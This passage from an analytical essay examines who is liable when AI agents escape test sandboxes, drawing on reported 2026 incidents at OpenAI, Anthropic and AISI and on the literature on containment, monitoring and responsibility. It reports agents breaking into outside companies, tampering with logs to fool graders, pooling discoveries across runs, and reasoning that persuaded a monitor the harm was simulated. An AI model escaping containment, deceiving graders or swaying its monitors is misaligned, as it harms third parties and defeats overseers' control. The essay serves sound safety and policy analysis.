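A company that takes on this duty may also lose ground to rivals that do not. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A year earlier, Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) had warned that two proposed bills would set American AI back. The objection is serious if the duty means giving up months of research, but weak if it only means checking whether a test machine is online. It is also stronger against a duty that binds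 one company than against one that binds them all. Kierans and colleagues argue that competition already pushes developers to neglect safety. That is a reason for a common rule, although an American law would not bind every Chinese rival.

### Preventing the harm most cheaply

The economic argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* appeared in 1970. Coleman explains that Calabresi changed the question from whether one person should compensate another to what society should do about accidents in general. His answer was to look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce accidents at the lowest cost:

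1. Society should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.
2. Making the cheapest cost avoider pay for accidents gives it a reason to prevent those that cost more than their prevention.
3. The party running an AI system can usually prevent an escape more cheaply than anyone else.
4. Therefore, that party should pay for escapes.

Suppose a test has a 2% chance of an escape that would cause $5 million of damage, an expected loss of $100,000. If a $20,000 check would remove the risk, a company that had to pay for the damage would have good reason to run the check. A $300,000 safeguard would not be worth buying, because it costs more than the expected loss. If the law makes the company pay only for accidents it should have prevented, anyone harmed because that safeguard was missing bears the loss. Coleman asks why victims should pay for a policy meant to benefit everyone.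 Calabresi proposed spreading such losses widely, for example through insurance.

Potential victims could also secure their own systems, which weakens the third premise. They need to do so anyway, because criminals attack them too, and good security helped Hugging Face notice the intruders before OpenAI did. But isolating one test costs far less than preparing every organisation on the internet for whatever model might get out.

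Parties that share the job of containment may each take too little care. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, analyses this problem in accidents that either of two parties could prevent when neither knows what prevention would cost the other. Care by one party reduces the chance of liability for both, which can give each less reason to take care itself. Anthropic and Irregular also took too little care when neither checked the open connection, though the cause was a misunderstanding rather than a calculation.

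In AISI's case, the institute could have restricted internet access at the lowest cost, while only the developers could have changed the models. People who accept the same economic reasoning disagree about the retailer's case. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the person closest to the accident, such as a doctor using a diagnostic system, often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has little power over the underlying risk. He would place liability on the party best able to observe, evaluate and govern that risk across many uses. The signs he lists for identifying that party include control over training data, model design and monitoring, which usually point to the developer.

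The no-fault proposal on LessWrong also assigns liability to the one party most capable of preventing harm, but it takes that party to be whoever runs the model. That party would be liable for the model's acts as if they were its own, so OpenAI would be treated as having itself hacked Hugging Face. A retailer that ran an open-weight model would be liable for its agent's break-in, but if a developer hosted the agent for the retailer, the developer would be liable instead. This rule is simple, and it stops companies from avoiding liability by switching to open models. However, it puts no pressure on a developer that trained and released a model someone else runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues more convincingly that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

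Coleman's deeper objection is that we cannot tell from cost alone who wronged whom. The maker of a program the agents exploited might have been able to fix its flaw cheaply, but that would not mean the maker attacked Hugging Face. Efficiency can help decide who should take precautions, but the other arguments better explain why the victim has a claim against the party that attacked it in particular.

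Even if protecting the public is the state's job, as some people think, a regulator needs duties to enforce. There are good reasons to want a competent regulator. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, notes that courts define reasonable care only after someone has been hurt, and that they rely on judges and juries who are not experts. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* criticises American juries for finding dangers in products that expert regulators have judged safe, such as the weedkiller Roundup. In September, senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

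Regulators also cannot watch everything. Coleman gives the example of careless driving, which the police could punish consistently only if they had an officer at every junction. Lawsuits let victims do some of the enforcement. And the state can create the danger itself, as it did in AISI's test.

### Which party each argument picks out

| Argument | OpenAI testing its own models | AISI testing others' models | Retailer using a bought agent |
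|---|---|---|---|
| Created the risk | OpenAI | AISI, which opened internet access | Retailer and developer, but weaker if the victim runs similar agents |
| Has the most control | OpenAI | AISI over the test, developers over training | Retailer over access, developer over training |
| Knows the most | OpenAI | Developers about the models, AISI about the test | Mainly the developer |
| Profits without consent | OpenAI | AISI only weakly, as it makes no profit | Both |
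| Prevents harm most cheaply | OpenAI | AISI for internet access | Disputed between the developer and whoever runs the model |

A developer testing its own model is the only party responsible for containing it. The current political argument is mostly about how to divide that duty once someone else has the model.

### Who holds which view now

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the September hearing that if a recklessly made AI product shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He also accused AI executives of announcing that their product was out of control and then denying responsibility for it, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

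Hawley's legislation divides the duty more evenly than his speeches do. With the Democrat Chris Murphy, he proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. The developer's part of the bill combines the arguments from control and knowledge. The operator's part requires actual knowledge, so a retailer that never considered what its agent might do could escape liability.

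Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that Congress should make both developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, focuses on developers. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The leading AI companies accepted part of the principle in a White House accord in September, agreeing that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

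The no-fault proposal goes furthest because it would extend to criminal law. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had intended the act, even if nobody at the company had. Commenters found this much harder to accept than paying compensation. One argued that a dog's owner should pay a bite victim's medical bills, but that the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose. Another doubted that prosecutors would charge OpenAI if a human employee had done what its agents did, and a third replied that prosecutors could at least charge the employee.

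## Whether a less capable party can reliably contain a more capable system

The arguments from control and from cheap prevention rest on the assumption that the party running an AI system can keep it within limits. Some philosophers and computer scientists have long doubted this for systems that are more capable than the party containing them. Whether they are right depends partly on what "reliably" means. A barrier that fails once in 100,000 runs would be very good for a single test but poor for a company that runs more than 100,000 tests.

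### The argument from the gap

The argument that a capability gap defeats containment runs as follows:

1. To contain a system, its guards must close every route by which it could escape.
2. The system needs only one open route.
3. A system that is more capable than its guards can find routes that they cannot imagine.
4. Guards cannot close a route that they cannot imagine.
5. Therefore, guards cannot reliably contain a system that is more capable than they are.

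The first two premises apply to any guard, and people who defend ordinary computer networks face the same imbalance. The third introduces the capability gap. The fourth is weaker than it seems, because unplugging a network cable closes every route that runs through it, including those nobody has thought of.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, argued that an AI far smarter than its programmers could persuade them to release it, even from a sealed computer with only a text channel to them. People who thought this setup was safe answered that they could just say no. To test this, Yudkowsky played the AI in a private online chat of at least two hours and offered the other player $10 for not releasing him. He reports in *Shut up and do the impossible* that his first opponent released him.

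The game is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called its results "strictly anecdotal". The players kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what worked. Under the rules he later wrote down, the gatekeeper had to keep talking and decide alone, whereas a laboratory can require several people to approve a release or forbid the conversation altogether. The rules also favored the gatekeeper in one way. Yudkowsky did not count it as a win if the AI got out by a trick, such as exploiting very limited internet access, although he thought a real AI could obviously do so. In July, AISI's agents had much wider internet access than that.

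In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed ways to control a superintelligence, a hypothetical system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises his survey. A developer can box the system in, handicap it with poor hardware or data, reward it for obedience, set tripwires that shut it down if it becomes dangerous, or try to give it safe goals. Bostrom discussed weaknesses in all these methods. With boxing, even a minimal channel of communication leaves some risk, while sealing the system off completely gives up the benefits of having built it.

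The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) agrees, but proposes containment as a temporary measure while developers test a system and try to make it safe in other ways, such as by giving it sound values. Experience with software suggests that they will not get this right at the first attempt, so the containment would have to hold through all the tests.

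### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues go further than Bostrom and claim that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose that someone has built a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any input D, and always gives the right answer about whether running R on D will harm people. Now take some other program T, with input I, and ask whether T ever stops. To find out, write a new program called HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then does something harmful. HaltHarm gets to the harmful step only if T stops, so:

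Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T stops on input I.

The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about what an arbitrary program will do.

The proof in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" is sound, but it supports a much weaker claim than the title. It shows that no checker can be right about every program, which still allows people to be right about a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many marks as possible before stopping. No general method can identify the busy beavers for every size of program, and when the paper was written, nobody had settled the case of programs with five internal states. The Busy Beaver Challenge, a collaboration,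 settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

The result also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A guard who blocks everything he cannot prove safe would never let a harmful action through, but he would fail this definition because he would also block many harmless actions. Someone running a hacking test can accept losing those harmless actions.

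The theorem also does not rule out confinement. Its proof assumes that running T harms nobody, because the computation is isolated from the outside world. If the machine running HaltHarm were isolated in the same way, its harmful step would not affect anyone. The theorem also does not depend on a capability gap, since a guard far cleverer than the system could not build a universal harm-checker either.

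Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Programmers can prove that certain restricted programs behave safely, but a superintelligence could run any program and would take in the state of the whole world. That is a good objection to proving the AI itself safe. It is weaker against confinement, where engineers need to check the barrier, which they can keep small and simple. Alfonseca and colleagues also grant that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are, for practical purposes, safe. They doubt that this "practical safety" would carry over to a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the question. The answer depends on how small a careful party can make the risk of escape, and how often it runs that risk.

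### Small chances over many runs

If each run has a chance p of ending in an escape, and the runs are independent, the chance that none of N runs ends in one is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, which gives a realistic figure for N. The values of p in the table are invented.

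| Chance of escape per run | Number of runs | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 141,006 | 76% |
| 1 in 1 million | 141,006 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 million | 141,006 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 14 million | 141,006 | 1.0% |

A barrier that holds 99,999 times out of 100,000 would probably fail at least once over a testing programme as large as one that a company has already carried out. To keep the chance of any failure during that programme below 1%, the company would need a barrier that fails less than about once in 14 million runs.

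No company could show that the failure rate is below 1 in 14 million by counting successes alone. To be 95% confident, it would need about 42 million runs without an escape, roughly 300 times as many as in the programme it wanted to protect. It would need some other reason to trust the barrier, such as knowing that the machine has no network connection.

The real rates in 2026 varied widely with the set-up. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with open internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, at least one such action is more likely than not in three runs. These figures count different kinds of misconduct by different models, so they do not measure how much internet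 access adds to the danger. But they make it implausible that a model has a single escape rate regardless of set-up, and much of p depends on choices the guards make.

### When runs affect one another

The formula assumes that each run's result is independent of the others, which is false if all the runs depend on the same barrier. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has left a test environment open, and that every run in an open environment escapes. The chance of at least one escape is then 1%, whether the company runs ten tests or ten thousand. With a shared barrier like this, the formula overestimates the chance of an escape but doesn't reflect how bad the failure would be, since all the runs would escape together. Anthropic's break-ins showed some of this clustering, as four of the first six involved the same exercise and hit the same company.

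The assumption fails in a more dangerous way when agents share what they find. If an escape takes three discoveries, and each run has a 1 in 100 chance of making any one of them, an isolated run has a one in a million chance of making all three and escaping. Across 1,000 isolated runs, the chance of an escape is about 0.1%. If each run instead leaves notes for the next, so that each only has to add the next discovery, the chance that 1,000 runs will produce all three rises to 99.7%, even though the individual runs are no more capable.

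At OpenAI, agents working on separate tasks left one another messages and passed on what they had learned. OpenAI concluded that this amplified their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". A developer that tests one agent in isolation could therefore badly underestimate what a thousand of them will do if they find a way to communicate.

The formula also ignores that guards can learn from earlier runs. If they notice an escape, they can close the route for every later run. Sharing creates traffic, which can help them notice. Heavy traffic exposed OpenAI's agents in early July, but the agents found another route within days. Whether the danger rises or falls over a long series of tests depends largely on whether the guards or the agents learn faster.

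### Guards with a better position

A jailer can hold a cleverer inmate because the jailer chose the building, has the keys and can call for help. People who run AI systems have some advantages that no jailer has. They can read a model's written reasoning, though it may be incomplete or dishonest. They can copy a model, put the copies in slightly different situations and compare what they do, as Anthropic did after its incidents. They can also keep records where the model cannot alter them. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of their actions to fool the automatic graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors saw.

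A system can far exceed its guards in one skill without exceeding them in every skill. The models that broke into Hugging Face were very good at finding flaws in software, but some got in one another's way. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. Guards can exploit such weaknesses, but it would be unwise to rely on the next model having them.

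The jailer comparison works less well when guards have to judge what a system tells them, because a person or a monitoring model, unlike a wall, may be open to persuasion. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The software maintainer whom AISI's agent pressed to accept its code refused, much as Yudkowsky's opponents had expected people to. But when Anthropic tried one of its own monitors on the Mythos 5 break-in, it found that reading the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. Showing a monitor only the model's actions might make it harder to persuade, but would also give it less evidence.

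### Cutting the connection

Physical disconnection is the best answer to the claim that guards cannot close escape routes they cannot imagine. A model on a computer with no link to any other cannot send anything over the internet, however skilled it is at hacking. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examines how a developer might justify a claim that its system is safe. It rates isolation as strong on practicality and on the greatest assurance it could provide, but weak on scalability, meaning how well the argument would hold up for much more powerful systems.

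Their account of the argument helps explain the mixed rating. A developer that relies on isolation has to show that the system can affect the world only through a few intended channels, such as conversations with a few trusted staff, and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. Better hacking skills do not help a model escape over a network it has no connection to. But a more capable model might give the staff a useful-looking program with a hidden flaw, which they would then carry out of the isolated environment themselves. Disconnection therefore answers the argument from the capability gap for network routes, but leaves Yudkowsky's argument about people largely unanswered.

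The other difficulty is the burden containment places on developers. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) warned that the strictest measures seemed too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt, and argued that lighter ones could still reduce the risk. OpenAI's sandbox was a compromise of this sort. Its agents needed to install software, so the company gave them a controlled way to do it. According to its technical report, the controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". The July break-in is therefore evidence that a controlled opening can fail, but not that a physically disconnected machine would have failed.

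A hacking test that lasts a day or two can usually be run fully disconnected from the internet, although this may make it less realistic. AISI used to enable internet access by default in its cyber tests but has since stopped. A retailer's ordering agent cannot work offline because it has to contact suppliers. Reliable containment is therefore much more plausible for tests than for most products.

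### AI guards and production safeguards

Human guards can use AI to watch other AI and to search their own barriers for routes that people would miss. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continually use their own AI agents to attack their defences. The argument from the gap leaves out this help. Including it weakens the fourth premise, because guards can close a route they could not have imagined if one of their models finds it first.

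OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested AI guards on the records of their own incidents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a system in which one model reviews another's risky actions before they take effect would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs it checked. Anthropic reported that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Another Anthropic system, which blocks dangerous actions by agents in some of its products, would have stopped two of the three incidents the company studied closely. These results are encouraging, but both companies ran the tests afterwards, when they knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and an unfamiliar kind of escape would be a harder test.

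Several monitors are better than one only if they do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors misses one dangerous action in 100. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same action about once in a million. If the same persuasive reasoning fools all of them, three monitors may be little better than one. OpenAI similarly concluded that security in general should use independent layers and not assume that any single control is fully robust. Monitors built from closely related models may not be independent.

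OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the July incident. Its evidence for this varies in strength. The filters that block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the test, but this proves little, because hacking was the assigned task and the filters would have flagged the permitted work as well as the break-in.

In an experiment OpenAI set up after the incident, models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. If a similar reduction applied to the hypothetical 1 in 100,000 chance of escape per run, the chance of at least one escape in 141,006 runs would fall from 76% to about 1.4%, still above a 1% target.

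The need to measure a model's full ability is a reason to switch off some of these protections during tests, but not a reason to go without monitoring. A system that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff does not make the model worse at hacking, so it need not distort the measurement. The capability gap therefore does not explain well why OpenAI failed to monitor its July tests in this way.

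### Ordinary mistakes

Several of the 2026 failures, such as the open connection in Irregular's tests, did not require an exceptionally intelligent system. Anthropic reported in July that its models had used basic techniques and had not found or exploited any complex flaws. OpenAI's incident is better evidence that a capability gap makes containment less reliable, because its agents exploited previously unknown flaws. However, staff had also let the tests continue despite warnings.

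Competent people could probably have contained the systems in most of these cases. But people will keep making mistakes, and a more capable system is more likely to use one to escape. OpenAI's technical report observes that security gaps often arise by accident, sometimes from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and that a group of agents may find and use a single error in an otherwise perfect environment.

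A more capable model can be more likely to escape even when staff are just as careful and it finds no route that they couldn't have foreseen. Suppose that staff leave one test environment in 1,000 open by mistake. A weak model that notices and exploits the opening only once in 100 times has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping per run. A stronger model that almost always does so has a chance close to 1 in 1,000.

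I think this is the most convincing version of the argument from the gap.

A system can escape containment without superhuman ingenuity if it searches for flaws more thoroughly than the people containing it do. They can guard against this by checking each environment before a test, adding a second barrier behind the first, and monitoring what happens.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

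In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. In February it had rated this risk as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The first claim in its argument was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or abilities to do harm in secret.

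In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's risk assessment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

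METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions. METR's judgement also concerns catastrophe, a much more severe outcome than escape. A model can break into several companies, as Anthropic's did, while the risk of catastrophe stays low.

If the rating is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, it may not hold for a more capable model. To justify the same rating, Anthropic would need stronger evidence that its safeguards work or that its models are aligned. It would also need to know when its models had become too capable for their limits to justify the rating, which is becoming harder to measure. METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with the 38 tasks it used in June, and said it would need more hard tasks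 to do so by testing alone. It still judged, from the wider evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

There may not be much time to build better tests. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

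Anthropic's report lists the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly as models get larger. If that happens, a developer may first discover that its model is capable enough to be dangerous during testing, while relying on the sandbox to contain the model.

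## What a developer owes if containment cannot be guaranteed

Philosophers have a principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A doctor, for example, has no duty to cure an incurable disease. Applied to containment, the principle seems to excuse the developer:

1. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. Nobody can guarantee that a highly capable AI system will stay contained.
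3. Therefore, nobody has a duty to guarantee it.
4. Therefore, a developer whose system escapes has done nothing wrong.

The second premise is plausible for systems that need some connection to the outside world, and the third step follows from the first two. The fourth step does not follow, because a developer that cannot guarantee containment can still be at fault for leaving a test machine online, just as a doctor who cannot cure a patient can still be at fault for prescribing the wrong drug.

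Some philosophers also reject the first premise. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *"Ought" Conversationally Implies "Can"* (1984) describes a man called Adams who promises to meet a friend at six, then goes to a film so far away that he can't get back in time. If his inability cancelled the duty, anyone could get out of a promise by making it impossible to keep. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that Adams still ought to meet his friend. Defenders of "ought implies can" reply that Adams did wrong earlier, when he went to the cinema. On either view, his inability doesn't excuse him, because he brought it about.

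### Moving the duty to an earlier choice

We blame a driver who was too drunk to avoid hitting a cyclist, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this "tracing" because they trace the blame back to a time when the person could still have acted differently. For a developer, those earlier choices are whether to train a system, how to test it and whether to release it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, takes a blunt version of this view, saying that AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

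The comparison with a drunk driver is imperfect. Drunk driving has almost no benefits to weigh against the danger, whereas AI research may have large ones. Drivers also know what alcohol does to them, but a developer may not know what a new model can do. A careful developer might be more like a driver who has an unexpected reaction to a prescribed medicine. We would not blame that driver, because taking the medicine was reasonable and the reaction was hard to foresee.

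Tracing therefore depends on how much the developer could foresee. Manuel Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, described a man whose rudeness goes back to a choice he made as a teenager, when he could not have foreseen whom he would later hurt. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that it was enough that he could foresee treating people badly in some way, even without the details. By the same reasoning, OpenAI did not need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular. It had trained a model to be very persistent and was testing its hacking skill with the usual filters off, so it could foresee that the model might hack something it shouldn't.

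When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, its agents had already taken control of software that many research jobs shared. OpenAI therefore had less excuse for any further failure of containment than it had when the tests first began.

OpenAI had already accepted that some duties begin before release. The April 2025 version of its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, even if the company did not plan to release the model. But OpenAI did not give any model that rating until 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. The requirement therefore had not applied to the research model that led the July break-in. A safeguard that depends on a rating does little to protect outsiders from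 a model that can already break into companies but has not received that rating.

OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. In August, when its evidence was still preliminary, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a Critical rating and tightened its security controls. Tightening controls before the answer is firm is a better rule for a developer that knows its measurements are uncertain.

### Effort, disclosure and repair

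Another answer is that nobody can guarantee containment, so a developer should instead have duties it can meet. These duties are to make a serious effort to prevent escapes, tell people when one happens and help repair the damage.

Serious effort takes a lot of computing power and staff time. OpenAI now monitors its models' internal activity and sends anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work. Yet this effort did not cover the outside evaluations in which Anthropic's July incidents took place. A developer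 can work very hard and still neglect the most dangerous part of its business, so the resources it commits are weak evidence of whether it has met its duty.

A developer can always disclose an escape it knows about, so inability does not excuse a failure to disclose. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on a website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechSpot reported that the authorities heard about it only in September, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. Part of such a delay may be excusable if the developer did not yet know about the incident. But a developer that has just discovered one serious escape has good reason to search for others, and it cannot use its failure to look as an excuse for long.

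Victims may want more than notice. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had said the day before that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete. It published the report about a month later. Some delay in publishing was reasonable, because disclosing an unrepaired flaw helps other attackers, but that does not justify delay in informing the victim.

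OpenAI has since adopted a policy of investigating any failure of its safeguards, even if it caused no harm, and disclosing it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal safety group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This makes it harder for one manager to hide an embarrassing incident, but the company still decides what to disclose.

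### Going ahead and bearing the cost

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, a developer might be justified in running a dangerous test and still have to pay for any damage it causes.

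The hiker, however, was in an emergency and had no other way to survive. Most developers choose when to run a test, and few tests are immediately needed to save a life. The furniture could also be replaced, but a developer cannot compensate someone its system has killed, and it may not have enough money to cover damage to thousands of organisations. Paying afterwards is therefore acceptable only when the worst likely harm is limited and the developer can afford to cover it. If an escape could do much more damage, the developer needs a stronger reason to go ahead at all.

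The answers differ when nobody has been careless. Suppose a developer checks its sandbox thoroughly and runs a useful test, but its model escapes through an unknown flaw in a computer chip and deletes a small firm's records. Nobody can trace the escape to a bad choice. A duty of effort and disclosure might require no more than prompt notice and technical help. Only a duty to bear the cost would ensure that the firm was compensated for its losses. Whether the law should require such payment without fault is a separate question.

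### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think blame is hard to assign even when a machine has done something terrible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) defines a "responsibility gap" as a mismatch between how we attribute responsibility and how we think we should. The term comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), who argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that a person can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions, but a machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways neither can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is fairly to blame for some of what they do.

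Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, the officer who sent it out did not choose this target, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for such deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons. A developer might instead be tempted to use the same gap in responsibility as an excuse after the harm is done.

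One reply, in Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compares autonomous weapons to bridges, for which society decides how much reliability to require. If a bridge falls short of the standard, its builders are to blame, and if the standard was too low, whoever set it is to blame. If a bridge meets a proper standard and still collapses, there may be nobody to blame, but that is bad luck and not a special ethical problem. This reply worked less well for containment in 2026, because nobody had agreed on how often a test could be allowed to end in a break-in.

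In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that automated systems usually act in collaboration with people, who set the goals, supervise the work and can stop or change the system. He concludes that those people should answer for what it does. This argument fits OpenAI's position fairly well in early July, when its staff were investigating the agents and could have ended the tests, but less well during the hours when agents were active and nobody was watching.

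Daniel Tigard (2021) points out in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that we hold one another responsible by demanding explanations and expecting people to change, as well as by blaming. Maximilian Kiener (2022) suggests in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* that people can close a responsibility gap by voluntarily taking responsibility. Anthropic did something like this when it approached its fixes as though it alone were responsible. But a company that takes responsibility voluntarily can also decide how much to take, so its victims need something firmer.

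The gap looks much smaller when the developer knew that it could not predict its system. Matthias excuses people for what they could not know, but such a developer knows that it is running a powerful machine whose behaviour may surprise it. A dog's owner cannot predict whom the dog will bite, yet Alexander and colleagues note that the law can hold animal owners strictly liable. Unpredictability is a reason for extra precautions, and a developer that ignores it can be at fault for taking the risk, even if it could not have foreseen the particular result.

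John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when a robot does serious harm, people want to punish someone but may find nobody who deserves it. Some of that gap remains here. If 700 people had knowingly joined the attack on Hugging Face, we would blame them for a deliberate crime. The OpenAI staff who let the tests resume were at worst careless, which deserves less blame, and it would be unfair to punish the staff more harshly to make up the difference.

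OpenAI's decision to restart its tests was a failure of communication, which could happen just as easily at a chemical plant. A company can prevent such failures by making sure warnings reach whoever has the power to stop the work, and it is at fault if it doesn't.

### The testing dilemma

A developer that never tests a model for dangerous abilities may release it without knowing what it can do. But measuring how well a model can hack requires letting it hack, often with its safeguards off. Anthropic observes that hacking evaluations tend to reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times, both of which make an escape more likely.

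Testers accept some risk because a test can prevent more expected damage than it causes. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous enough to cause $1 billion of damage if released, and a test would reveal the danger 80% of the time. If the developer would then hold the model back, the test prevents an expected loss of $40 million (5% × 80% × $1 billion). If the test also has a 1% chance of an escape that does $50 million of damage, the expected loss from testing is $500,000.

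The calculation assumes that the developer will release the model even if it skips the test. If the developer withholds the model instead, the public avoids both losses. A company therefore cannot justify a dangerous test just by citing the dangers of ignorance, because much of that danger comes from its own plan to release the model. The argument for testing is stronger for a public body such as AISI, which tests models that others will release anyway.

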